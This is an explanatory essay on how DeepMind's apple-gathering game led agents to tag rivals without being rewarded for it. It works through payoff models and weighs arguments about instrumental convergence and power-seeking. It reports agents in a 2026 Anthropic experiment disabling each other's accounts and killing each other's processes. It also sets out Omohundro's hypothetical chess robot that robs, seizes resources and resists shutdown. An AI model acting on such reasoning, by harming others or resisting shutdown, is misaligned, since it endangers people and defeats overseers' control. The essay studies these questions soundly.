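# Why a simple goal can imply harming others: reward design and the apple-gathering game

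## The apple game and the question it raises

Researchers at DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory in London, built a small computer game called Gathering to study when learning programs share a resource and when they fight over it. The game became widely known in February 2017 because the programs learned to shoot each other, although nobody had rewarded them for shooting. It shows a general problem in reward design, the work of writing down what a learning program should achieve. An objective that doesn't mention other parties can still make it useful to harm them.

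*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes a game in which two players gather apples on a grid. A player earns one point for each apple collected, and the apple grows back after a fixed delay. Each player can also fire a beam straight ahead. A second hit removes the rival from the game for a set number of steps, which the paper calls tagging. Tagging gives the shooter no points and takes none from the victim. At every step, a player can move in one of four directions, turn left or right, fire, or stand still, for a total of eight choices. One play of the game, called an episode, lasts 1,000 steps.

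The researchers varied how long an apple takes to regrow, which determines how scarce apples are, and the removal time, which is the number of steps a tagged player stays out. The paper calls removal time "conflict-cost", which can mislead, since the player who took the hits is the one removed. The trained players mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful, but fired often when apples were scarce or removal times were long.

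Researchers still use the game. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had language models write programs to play a ten-player version in which apples and tagged players return after 25 steps.

### Agents, rewards and goals

Each player in Gathering is an agent, meaning a program that receives some information about its surroundings at every step and selects an action. The term doesn't imply that the program has a mind. Each DeepMind agent received a coloured picture of the squares near it, reaching 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side.

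The reward function is the rule that gives an agent a number for what happens at each step, and training adjusts the agent to increase the total. In Gathering, the number is 1 for an apple and 0 for everything else. Leibo and colleagues' mathematical framework allows the reward to depend on what both players do, but they didn't use that option. An agent's reward for an apple is the same whether its rival has fifty apples or none, so it gets nothing extra for collecting more than its rival, a detail that many accounts of the game get wrong.

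A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions from what it observes. A person can write one by hand, and in Gallego's experiment a language model wrote them as Python code. The DeepMind agents learned theirs by trial and error. Each agent held an estimate, written *Q*, of how much reward would eventually follow from each of the eight actions, given the picture in front of it. At the start of training the agent acted at random. Later it mostly took the action with the highest estimate and acted at random about one time in ten. The training procedure corrected the estimates from stored experience, using this rule:

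$$Q(o,a) \leftarrow Q(o,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(o',a') - Q(o,a)\,\bigr]$$

Here *o* is what the agent observed, *a* the action it took, *r* the reward it got, and *o′* what it observed next. The "max" term is the highest estimate available in that next situation. The rule adds this to the reward just received and moves the old estimate towards the sum, with α setting how far.

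The remaining symbol, γ, is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later reward counts compared with immediate reward. A reward is multiplied by γ once for each step it is delayed. Leibo and colleagues used 0.99 as their default, so an apple collected 25 steps later counted for about 0.78 of an apple now, and one collected 69 steps later for about half.

These pieces explain how an unrewarded act acquires value. Early in training, the agents fire at random and occasionally hit. A hit brings a reward of 0, but after it the agent can collect every apple on the map without competition. As it collects them, its estimate for that situation rises, and the update rule passes part of the higher estimate back, step by step, to the act of firing. The procedure takes no account of the rival's interests. If γ were 0, no value would pass back, and the agent would never estimate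 firing to be better than standing still.

Apples are therefore the agent's final goal, which it pursues for its own sake. The rival's absence is an instrumental goal, which it pursues because it helps to reach another goal. The results support this reading, since the agents made little use of the beam when apples were plentiful, as one would expect if the rival's absence mattered only for the apples it freed. One game cannot settle the much larger claim, known as instrumental convergence, that agents with very different final goals would tend to share such instrumental goals. The word "goal" also applies only loosely to these agents. It describes what their behaviour was useful for and does not imply that the network contained an explicit plan. Each agent treated its rival as part of the environment and did not reason about how the rival was learning.

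A designer's stated goal is what the reward function or written instruction literally specifies. The intended goal is what the designer wanted, including conditions never written down. In the DeepMind experiment, these were nearly the same. Leibo and colleagues wanted to test whether conflict would emerge when apples were scarce, and they put the beam in the game for that purpose. Conflict did emerge, so from their point of view nothing went wrong.

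The gap between the stated and intended goals appears when someone uses the same reward function for practical work. Suppose a grower buys two picking machines and scores each one on the apples it brings in. She assumes the machines won't disable each other, so she doesn't include that in the scoring. A machine that disables the other and then picks alone does well on her stated goal but defeats the intended one. Her harvest may also shrink, since Gallego points out that aggression wastes time and lowers the players' combined total.

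### "Highly aggressive"

Much of the press in 2017 instead described the behaviour as a matter of temperament. Quartz's *Google's AI got "highly aggressive" when competition got stressful* said it raised questions about "human-like emotional responses". ScienceAlert's story, first published that February, began with Skynet, the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films, and said DeepMind's system turned aggressive when it "feels like it's about to lose". The story's original headline, preserved in OODA Loop's *Google's new AI has learned to become "highly aggressive" in stressful situations* (2017), emphasised stress. HuffPost UK's *Google's New AI Becomes 'Highly Aggressive' To Get What It Wants* offered an insight into the "psychology" of selfish machines.

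The phrase "highly aggressive" comes from the research paper, where it has a narrow meaning. Leibo and colleagues defined aggressiveness as the number of times an agent fired divided by the time both players were in the game, so a highly aggressive policy is one that fires often.

The researchers also wrote of "greed" and "fear", which partly excuses the press. In game theory these words can describe comparisons between payoffs, without requiring any feelings. A game has greed if a player gets more by exploiting a peaceful partner than when both are peaceful, and fear if a player does better in a mutual fight than as the only peaceful party. HuffPost UK and ScienceAlert each quoted the researchers' sentence about greed without this definition, so a reader would naturally take greed to mean a motive.

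The agents were not designed to feel stress or emotion. Leibo and colleagues name several factors, including trust and emotion, that psychologists use to explain human cooperation, and state that their agents have no internal variables that directly correspond to these. An agent also could not sense that it was about to lose. Gathering has no losers, because the reward function never compares the players, and the picture each agent received had one coloured pixel per map square and no score. Leibo said in Bloomberg News' *Google DeepMind Researches Why Robots Kill or Cooperate* (2017) that the agents had no short-term memory and so could not infer what the other agent intended.

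Quartz also reported that the agents had played 40 million rounds. The paper gives 40 million training *steps*, or about 40,000 games at 1,000 steps each. This is consistent with DeepMind's summary for general readers, *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, in which Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) wrote that the agents played "many thousands of times". It is also consistent with the "thousands of iterations" that Morris (2017) reported for Fortune in *Google is Studying How Robots Will Collaborate*.

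Other coverage was calmer. Engadget's *DeepMind is using games to test AI aggression and cooperation* (2017) said that the rules decide whether AI programs help each other or turn on each other. IFLScience traced the alarming phrase back to the paper and concluded that a simple objective does not tell you whether a system will cooperate. *Deepmind discovers the prisoners dilemma* (2017), from the REINS research project at Utrecht University, said that for now we can say only that the program "optimises a function".

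### Loukides's objection, and two questions

Mike Loukides, an editor and executive at the technical publisher O'Reilly Media, thought even the calm accounts made too much of the result. What does the experiment tell us? "Nothing at all", answered Loukides (2017), in *Artificial intelligence*. If a game allows players to fire lasers at opponents, a program that learns the game will fire lasers at opponents. Nobody should expect it to work out for itself that shooting is wrong, unless somebody had programmed in "some sort of guilt module", which as far as he knew did not exist. A computer would shoot only where shooting was part of an efficient strategy, and never out of fear or for fun. His advice was to leave the weapon out: "Don't give your AIs guns." (The World Economic Forum reprinted the piece as *AI learned to betray others. Here's why that's okay* (2017), which brought back some of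 the drama he had tried to remove.)

Loukides is right that the designers made the shooting possible and that emotion had nothing to do with it. But "nothing at all" goes too far. The beam was in every version of the game, so its presence can't explain why the agents' use of it changed with the supply of apples. He also writes that machines "only learn what we tell them to learn", which fits this case badly, because the designers told these agents, through the reward function, only to collect apples.

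His remedy works well in Gathering, where the beam's only use is to remove the rival and a programmer can delete it. It is harder to apply when agents can do harm with the same tools they need for the job. Slashdot's *Anthropic Discovers AI Agents Given Conflicting Instructions Soon Tried to Sabotage* quotes a description of a 2026 experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which three agents had to rewrite the same piece of software, each in a different programming language. The agents disabled one another's user accounts and killed one another's running processes, using ordinary powers on a shared computer rather than a tool made for attack.

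The dispute leaves two questions open. One is whether the objective causes the harm. Agents with the same reward function were peaceful in some versions of Gathering and shot each other often in others, so the reward function cannot be the whole cause. Scarce apples, an available beam, a discount factor high enough for later apples to matter and a learner able to aim all seem to play a part. Designers will choose different fixes depending on which factor they think matters most, such as rewriting the reward function or removing the beam.

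The other question is whether feelings or values would remove the harm. In 2017, some reporters worried that the agents had emotions, while Loukides pointed out that they lacked guilt, and ScienceAlert ended by urging people to build a "helpful nature" into their machines. For an agent that learns from reward, guilt could be one more term in the reward function that lowers the agent's reward when it gets ahead of others. It is less clear whether such a term would stop the shooting. Loukides remarks that humans have guilt and shoot anyway, and that the guilt tends to come afterwards.

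Payne (2017), in *Opening salvo fired in coming war with machines*, argues that human cooperation, with its empathy and skill at reading other minds, grew out of a long history of conflict between groups. He argues that DeepMind's agents have no such history and cooperate or fight only for individual gain. But groups of AI systems will still face scarce resources, may come into conflict over them, and will need to predict one another, so their lack of anger is not much comfort.

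No single kind of evidence is enough to answer these questions. A calculation can show that tagging raises the total an agent is maximising under given rules, but not that a learner will discover this. Training experiments show what learners do discover. They are also the best tool for finding causes, at least in small artificial worlds, because researchers can change one condition at a time. With language models, experimenters can test goals stated in ordinary words, but these models have also learned from a great deal of human writing about rivalry and fair play, so it is hard to tell how much of their behaviour comes from the goal. Incidents show that such harm has reached real people and markets, but nobody can rerun an incident with a different objective to see whether the harm goes away.

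## When removing a rival pays: a calculation

Tagging earns no points, so an agent can gain from it only through the apples it collects afterwards. A small illustrative model of the apple game shows when tagging is worthwhile. The model leaves out the map, the walking and the learning. Its numbers are invented, except for the removal time of 25 steps, which matches Gallego's version.

Two agents share an orchard. Apples appear at a rate of *L* per step, and any apple that nobody collects disappears. (In Gathering, an uncollected apple stays, but the next one can't start growing until an agent takes it, so leaving apples uncollected reduces the supply there too.) Each agent can collect at most *c* = 0.35 apples per step. When both are collecting, they split the supply evenly. An agent that attacks spends *k* = 10 steps chasing and aiming, and collects nothing while its rival has the orchard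 to itself. The rival is then removed from the orchard for *N* = 25 steps. The reward is the same as in Gathering.

The first case is a scarce supply, with *L* = 0.4. An attacker spends 10 steps aiming, and its rival is then absent for 25. Over those 35 steps, a peaceful agent with a peaceful rival collects 0.2 × 35 = 7 apples. An attacker collects nothing while aiming and then 0.35 per step for 25 steps, which makes 8.75 apples, or 1.75 more than it would get peacefully. The victim gets only the 3.5 apples it picks while the attacker is aiming, so it loses 3.5, twice what the attacker gains. The other 1.75 apples the victim loses go uncollected, because a single agent can't keep up with the supply.

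When *L* = 1.0, apples are so plentiful that each agent collects at its full speed of 0.35 apples per step whether or not the other is there. Peace yields 12.25 apples over 35 steps, and an attack still yields 8.75. The attacker loses 3.5 apples, the number it could have picked during the ten steps it spent aiming.

In general, an attack pays when

$$N\,\min(L,\,c) \;>\; (N+k)\,\min(L/2,\,c)$$

where "min" means the smaller of the two values. The left side is what the attacker collects alone, and the right side is what it would have collected in peace over the whole period. With the numbers above, tagging pays whenever *L* is below 0.5. If *L* stays at 0.4 and the removal time varies instead, the condition becomes 0.35*N* > 0.2(*N* + 10), so tagging pays once the rival stays out for more than about 13 steps.

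The two thresholds depend on each other. At *L* = 0.6, an attack yields a net gain only if it removes the rival for more than 60 steps. From *L* = 0.7 upwards, no removal time is long enough, because a peaceful agent already collects as fast as it can and gains nothing from having the orchard to itself. Leibo and colleagues gave this explanation for the peace they saw in their richest settings, where apples came back faster than one agent could gather them. When *L* falls below 0.35, an attack yields a net gain for any removal time longer than the aiming time, but the gain shrinks with the supply of apples. The gain is greatest at *L* = 0.35, at about 2.6 apples.

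### Why foresight favours the attack

The attacker collects 0.2 fewer apples than it would in peace during each of the ten steps it spends aiming, then 0.15 more during each of the 25 steps it has alone. Its total stays below the peaceful total until the 24th step.

The discount factor γ therefore matters a great deal, since it shrinks the later gains more than the early costs. With discounting, the two policies are worth

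$$\text{peace} = 0.2\sum_{t=0}^{34}\gamma^t \qquad\qquad \text{attack} = 0.35\sum_{t=10}^{34}\gamma^t$$

At γ = 0.99, DeepMind's default, the attack is worth about 7.0 and peace about 5.9. At γ = 0.9, the attack is worth about 1.1 and peace 1.95. An apple ten steps away then counts for about a third of an apple now, so the orchard has lost most of its value by the time the attacker has it to itself. The two policies are worth the same at a γ just above 0.96. A short-sighted agent leaves its rival alone only because the benefit of attacking is too far off. Leibo and colleagues gave the same explanation for why their trained agents tagged more when they discounted the future less.

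In the model above, looking further ahead gives an agent a reason to shoot. People usually associate foresight with restraint, which fits dilemmas with the opposite timing, where the selfish choice brings a gain at once and a loss later. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) reserves "intertemporal" for dilemmas in which defecting is the best choice in the short run. Overharvesting is an example. In Harvest, a related game that *Gossip Agents* (2026) uses, apples regrow at a rate that depends on how many remain nearby, and they stop regrowing where players have stripped an area bare. An agent that looks further ahead in Harvest therefore has a reason to leave some apples unpicked.

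### The four payoffs

The calculation so far assumes that the rival never shoots back. To allow for a rival that also attacks, game theorists use four payoffs. *R*, the reward, is what each player gets when both cooperate. *P*, the punishment, is what each gets when both defect. *T*, the temptation, goes to a player who defects against a cooperator, and *S*, the sucker's payoff, goes to that cooperator. In a game that lasts many steps, cooperating and defecting are policies rather than single moves, so Leibo and colleagues define the payoffs as the long-run reward from each pairing of policies. In the orchard, cooperating means never aiming at the rival, and defecting means aiming whenever the rival is present.

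With *L* = 0.4 and no discounting, peace gives an average payoff per step of *R* = 0.20. A lone attacker collects 8.75 apples over 35 steps, so *T* = 0.25, and its victim collects 3.5, so *S* = 0.10. Calculating *P* takes one more assumption, that if both agents aim, neither collects anything for 10 steps and then chance decides which drops out. Each has an even chance of 25 steps alone, so *P* = 0.125.

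Leibo and colleagues call a situation a social dilemma when the payoffs satisfy four inequalities:

1. *R* > *P*: mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection.
2. *R* > *S*: mutual cooperation is better than cooperating with a defector.
3. 2*R* > *T* + *S*: two cooperators do better in total than a defector and its victim.
4. *T* > *R*, called greed, or *P* > *S*, called fear, or both.

*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) describes the third condition as a preference of the group, whereas the others compare outcomes for one player. The third condition also means that two players can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

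The orchard satisfies all four conditions, since 0.20 is more than 0.125 and more than 0.10, 0.40 is more than 0.35, and both greed and fear are present. Its payoffs also follow the order *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*, which defines the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the usual story, told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), two suspects in separate cells each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, both do worse than if both had kept silent. In the orchard, attacking gets an agent 0.25 instead of 0.20 when its rival is peaceful, and 0.125 instead of 0.10 when its rival attacks. If both agents attack for this reason, each gets 0.125 instead of the 0.20 it would get if both were peaceful. In DeepMind's game, too, most of the settings that qualified as social dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas.

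The third inequality holds here only because a lone agent leaves some apples unpicked. If *L* is 0.35 or less, the attacker can collect everything, and *T* + *S* equals 2*R*. The attack then just moves apples from the victim to the attacker. By Leibo and colleagues' strict definition, that orchard is no longer a social dilemma, although the attacker still gains as much by attacking. (The Stanford Encyclopedia's looser version of the condition allows the two sides to be equal.) An agent can therefore gain by harming a rival even when the group loses nothing from a one-sided attack.

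### Greed and fear

A player can attack out of greed, when its rival is peaceful, or out of fear, when its rival will attack anyway. Leibo and colleagues explain that fear arises in Gathering because a player that never shoots gets no time alone with the apples, whereas two aggressive players tend to take turns tagging each other, so each gets some.

A dilemma can involve greed, fear, or both. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) gives the standard names, which are Chicken for greed alone, Stag Hunt for fear alone, and Prisoner's Dilemma for the two together. Changing one number in the orchard at a time produces each of these games.

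| Supply *L* | Removal time *N* | *T* | *R* | *P* | *S* | Motive | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.10 | Greed and fear | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 0.4 | 15 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.105 | 0.14 | Greed | Chicken |
| 0.6 | 25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.10 | Fear | Stag Hunt |

With the shorter removal time, an agent still gains slightly by attacking a peaceful rival, but a fight wastes so much time that an agent under attack does better to keep picking apples. With more apples, neither agent gains by starting a fight, but an agent that expects an attack does better to attack as well.

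More apples therefore remove greed in this model, but not fear. Even at *L* = 1.0, *P* (0.125) is higher than *S* (0.10). Two peaceful agents would have no reason to start shooting, but two agents already shooting at each other could continue even when apples are plentiful, because neither gains by being the only one to stop. Shortening the removal time to 20 steps or fewer would remove fear, because an agent gains by fighting back only if the removal time is more than twice the aiming time.

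*P* is also the payoff that depends most on the details of the rules. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) changed a version of Gathering in which two agents could tag each other in the same step, because the agents got stuck in a loop of removing each other and neither could collect anything. Under the old rule, *P* in the orchard would fall to zero, fear would disappear as a motive and the game would become Chicken.

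With more than two players, the payoffs depend on how many of the others cooperate. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* defines fear as an advantage to defecting when few others cooperate, and greed as an advantage to defecting when most do. A larger group also makes tagging less worthwhile, because removing one rival benefits every remaining player while only the attacker loses picking time. If *n* agents share a scarce supply evenly, and the remaining agents can pick all of it, attacking one rival gains the attacker apples only when the removal time exceeds *k*(*n* − 1). With *k* = 10, that is 10 steps for two agents and 90 for ten.

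### What the result depends on

Attacking increases the attacker's reward in this model because both agents want the same apples, one can remove the other, nobody punishes the attacker later, and the reward doesn't count the effect on the rival. Changing any of these conditions can change this result.

Without rivalry, removing another player gains nothing, as the orchard with *L* above 0.7 shows. The orchard's supply is fixed, so a rival can only take apples that already exist. In Harvest, a rival can also destroy the source of future apples by overharvesting. The agents in *Gossip Agents* first overharvested until their returns collapsed, and later learned to use the beam to keep some players out while the rest lived off the regrowing apples. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) describes a similar game, in which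 tagging removes a player for 50 steps and carries no direct penalty for either side. Tagging can ease the dilemma there by reducing the number of players harvesting at once. Attacks are wasteful in the orchard, but where a shared stock can collapse, excluding some players may protect the harvest, although the excluded players still lose out.

A designer can also prevent attacks by deleting the beam, as Loukides advised, or, if that isn't possible, discourage them by making the beam slower to use. With *L* = 0.4 and a removal time of 25 steps, attacking is no longer worthwhile once aiming takes 19 steps. By the same calculation, an agent that aims badly has less reason to attack than one that aims well.

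Giving the attacker some reward for its rival's apples, or a penalty for firing, would also change the result, since its advantage is only 1.75 apples.

### Retaliation

The model also assumes that an attack has no consequences once the victim returns. Suppose instead that the agents play a series of 35-step rounds, and that after each round there is a probability *p* of another. The rival is peaceful until the first attack and attacks in every round after that. An agent that attacks now gets 8.75 apples in this round and, with both sides shooting from then on, an average of 4.375 in each later one. An agent that keeps the peace gets 7 in every round. Peace is at least as good when

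$$\frac{7}{1-p} \;\ge\; 8.75 + \frac{4.375\,p}{1-p}$$

which means when *p* is at least 0.4. Foresight now helps to keep the peace, because an agent that cares about later rounds has more to lose from a lasting fight. (As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, it makes little mathematical difference whether *p* is the chance of another round or a discount on its payoffs.)

A milder rule is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did in the previous one. It stops retaliating once the other player cooperates, so it deters less than a rival that never stops shooting, and in the orchard it sustains cooperation only when *p* is at least 0.5. Tit for tat won two well-known computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised, but its reputation has since fallen somewhat. In a later tournament modelled closely on Axelrod's, it came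 fourteenth out of fifty.

Reciprocity makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two agents that always attack are also in equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing its policy alone. The folk theorem shows that repeated play allows equilibria with any amount of mutual cooperation, from none to full. Peace is also harder to justify if both players know which round is the last. Neither can punish the other after that round, so both attack in it. That leaves no reason for restraint in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In long games, human players usually follow this logic only in the last few rounds.

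DeepMind's agents had no short-term memory, so they could not retaliate against a rival for an earlier attack. An agent that gave more weight to future rewards placed a higher value on having the apples to itself, and it faced no threat of retaliation that might have restrained it.

The threat also fails if the victim never comes back. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, model two adversaries who compete for a prize in every period. They can settle, in which case both must keep paying for arms, or fight, which destroys part of the prize and eliminates the loser for good. The winner takes the whole prize from then on and no longer needs arms. If *D* is the value that fighting destroys and *A* is what the two sides together spend on arms each period, fighting pays when the chance of another period exceeds

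$$p^* = \frac{D}{A + D}$$

so conflict becomes more likely as the future becomes more important. They tested this on 72 people in a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, using a prize of 100 points, arms costing 30 points for each side and destruction of 30, which puts *p*\* at one third. Participants chose either to split the prize or to let a random draw pick a winner. They chose conflict 27% of the time when there was no chance of another round, 63% when the chance was one half and 66% when it was three quarters. The last two figures are too close to tell apart statistically, but both are far above the first. The 27% is also notable, because with no later rounds conflict was worth an average of 5 points and splitting was worth 20.

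This supports the point about elimination, but the reason for fighting is different in the orchard. McBride and Skaperdas's adversaries are evenly matched, and they fight to escape the cost of staying armed. If arms were free, *p*\* would be 1 and fighting would never be worthwhile. Peace in the orchard requires no spending, and an agent attacks because a peaceful rival is certain to lose.

Other work on war reaches similar conclusions about patience. *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2000) argues that a peaceful settlement means giving up the chance of a permanent advantage. *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996) finds that conflict in its model wastes more when the parties value the future more highly. Streich and Levy, quoted in *The Dark Side of the Future*, write that cooperation in a repeated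 Prisoner's Dilemma requires players who care enough about the future, whereas a declining power that cares more about the future has more reason to go to war now.

Tagging falls between these cases. The victim returns after 25 steps and could shoot back, so a rival with a memory could deter the attack. If a hit removed the victim for the rest of the game, the victim could not retaliate, and greater foresight would only make the attack more attractive.

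## Instrumental convergence: arguments, theorems and objections

In DeepMind's apple-gathering game, each agent had one goal and one rival for it. If the thesis of instrumental convergence is true, agents with almost any goal, from winning at chess to curing a disease, have reason to acquire resources. Many of its defenders add that this would bring them into conflict with whoever already holds those resources. If these defenders are right, the apple game is a small example of a general pattern.

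The debate often treats three claims as one: that resources are useful for almost any goal, that other agents are obstacles to getting them, and that eliminating those agents is the best response. In the orchard with scarce apples, all three hold for as long as the rival is away, and a few lines of arithmetic can show this because the model specifies what each action gains or loses. For goals in general, each claim needs its own argument. The argument that resources are useful is fairly good, but the argument for elimination depends heavily on how much stronger one party is than the other.

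### Omohundro's chess robot

The argument goes back to Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher in Palo Alto, California. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, set out to show that a harmless goal does not make an AI system harmless. Advanced systems of any design, he argued, would share certain "drives", by which he meant tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute presentation of the paper, goes through the argument in order:

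1. An intelligent system has a goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it. It makes no difference what the goal is or how engineers built the system.
2. Improving its own software or hardware is one such action. An improvement pays off for the rest of the system's existence, so the system will seek to improve itself.
3. A system with inconsistent preferences wastes resources. One that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles. A system that removes such faults ends up acting as if it maximised the expected value of a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome.
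4. The system will protect its utility function, because a later version with other goals would stop serving the present ones. It will also protect itself, since a chess robot wins no more games once somebody has switched it off.
5. Space, time, energy and matter help with almost every goal, so the system will want more of them.

Such a system could harm others because, as noted in the last step, it has no prior concern about whom it hurts in getting those resources. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, described what this could mean for a robot whose utility function rewards only winning chess games against good players. The robot could use money for books and tutors, and computing power for its calculations, so it has a reason to rob banks and break into computers. If a roboticist keeps trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill him, because nothing in its utility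 function gives murder a negative weight. Where others hold resources, such systems will be motivated to take them "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder".

That list starts with trade, and the five steps don't explain why a system would go further down it. Giving murder zero weight removes one reason against it without adding a reason for it. DeepMind's reward function also gave tagging zero weight, and its agents seldom tagged when apples were plentiful. To predict that the robot will kill, Omohundro must also assume that killing wins more games than the alternatives, after the robot has allowed for failure, retaliation and its need for good opponents.

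*AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's forecast, distinguishes the weaker claim that an AI of a generic design could end up with these drives from the stronger claim that it very likely would. It finds strong evidence in his paper for the weaker claim. Omohundro expected the drives to do harm unless designers added "prosocial terms" to the utility function, and he also wanted laws and enforcement for machines.

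### Bostrom on why enough is never enough

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, named the instrumental convergence thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defends two complementary theses. The orthogonality thesis states that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so we can't rely on a very intelligent machine to see that counting grains of sand is pointless. The instrumental convergence thesis states that some things would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals, but nobody would say they have a drive to file them.

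Bostrom argues that how much is enough for an agent depends on its technology. This is his reply to the objection that an agent with enough resources would stop acquiring them, as in the orchard, where an agent that already picks as fast as it can gains nothing from more apples. An agent with mature technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything, including faster computation, backup systems and defences. Acquiring more resources would also become easier. A single self-copying space probe could start a process that colonises much of the observable universe, so even small benefits could justify the launch.

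A modest goal does not guarantee restraint either. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can keep using resources to check the count and whether each paperclip meets the specification. Each check adds less confidence than the one before, but the agent continues as long as no other action has a higher expected value. This applies to an agent that maximises expected value, for which even a tiny gain in probability counts. An agent that accepts any plan above some threshold does not need the extra checks, but it might accept a plan to build a powerful maximiser, since that would also meet the threshold.

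Bostrom concludes that an agent calculating the decimals of pi would in many situations have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and, if possible, to eliminate potential threats. He adds in a note that humans might be threats and are certainly physical resources.

He also allows that gathering and converting resources may not be worthwhile for agents that have no easy way to do it, or for agents that compete with others of similar power. He writes that uncertainty about whether powerful rivals exist complicates an agent's strategy in ways that nobody fully understands. His most confident predictions concern a "singleton", an agent with no serious rivals. His argument applies least well to equals, such as the two players in Gathering.

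The thesis also depends on what it means to raise the chances of success, and in particular on which alternative an action is compared with. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that such arguments need an account of what it is to promote a goal, and that the existing accounts he examines undermine the alarming conclusion. In a made-up case, an agent has a 50% chance of success if it ignores a rival, 60% if it removes the rival and 80% if it hires the rival. Removing the rival promotes the goal compared with doing nothing, but it is a worse choice than hiring the rival.

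Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, challenges two ways that leading arguments for AI catastrophe rely on instrumental convergence. They use it to predict that AI systems will seek power, since power is valuable to agents with many different goals. They also use it to argue that making AI safe is difficult, since it's hard to find useful goals for which power would not be valuable. Bostrom's definition does go from what would help an agent to what agents are likely to pursue, which doesn't follow automatically. Something can help with a goal and still not be worth what the agent must give up to get it, and an agent can pursue something without pursuing it to the point of disaster.

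### Counting the options

Mathematicians can make part of the argument exact without knowing what an agent wants. Suppose an agent must choose between sharing a place with another agent and having it to itself. Sharing leads to only one final outcome, while being alone lets it choose among three others. Someone who knows nothing about the agent's goal might treat the value of each outcome as an independent draw from the same continuous distribution. Each of the four outcomes then has a 1/4 chance of being the best, so there is a 3/4 chance that the agent must be alone to reach the best one.

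Counting rankings gives the same figure without probabilities. Four outcomes can be ranked in 24 ways, and the shared outcome comes first in six of them. In any of those six, swapping the shared outcome with one of the other three produces a ranking that favours being alone, so three rankings favour being alone for each one that favours sharing.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They worked with Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between states and the next state depends only on the current state and action. If the part of the map that one action leads to contains a copy of the part that another action leads to, plus something extra, then more reward functions favour the larger part. The proof uses the same kind of swap. Moving the rewards to the matching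 states turns any reward function that favours the smaller part into one that favours the larger.

To connect this with power, they define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals and measure it by an average:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\bigl[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\bigr]$$

Here *R* is a reward function, and *V*\* is the most discounted reward an agent with that function could collect starting from state *s*. The formula subtracts the reward for being in *s*, which the agent cannot control, and averages over the possible reward functions. The fraction in front turns the total into something like a reward per step. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a state with a single unchanging future has a POWER of 1/2. A state from which the agent can reach any of three lasting outcomes has a POWER of 3/4, the average value of the highest of three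 draws.

A switched-off agent has one unchanging future. Turner and colleagues therefore find the symmetry they need in many environments where the agent can be shut down or destroyed. In those environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. This supports the idea that options are useful for most goals, without assuming that machines have humanlike instincts.

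The result has limits, some of which the same researchers identified. With a discount factor of 0, an agent considers only the next state, so when rewards are independent and identically distributed, a path with many later options is no more likely to be best than a path with few. An action that leads to more POWER is also not always more likely to be optimal. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives a case in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the action leading to 3/4 is optimal with probability only 1/3.

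Nor does it follow that an agent should pay for extra options. In the sharing example, suppose the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that getting rid of the other agent costs *k*. The probability that being alone is still the better choice is

$$\tfrac{3}{4}-k+\tfrac{1}{4}k^4$$

This is 75% if a fight uses up none of the range between the worst and best possible outcomes. It drops to about 50% if the fight uses up a quarter of that range, which is enough to cancel the advantage, and to about 27% if it uses up half.

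The example also assumes that the other agent closes off outcomes. That assumption isn't part of the theorem, which applies to whatever map the modeller draws. If working with the other agent opened five outcomes and being alone left three, the same counting would give a 3/8 probability that the best outcome requires being alone. Option counting can support coexistence as easily as conflict, depending on whether others restrict or expand what an agent can do.

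### Goals do not come out of a hat

One objection to averaging over every possible goal is that designers don't choose goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER depends on the goals one averages over. If the agent's only reward came from being switched off, the switched-off state would have the greatest POWER. Their claim that "most" reward functions favour options is about how many functions do so, and it doesn't determine which one a company will write. A defender of convergence can answer that people build machines to get things done, so useful goals tend to be ones that options help achieve. That may well be true, but it is an observation about human purposes, and nobody has derived it from the symmetry of a map.

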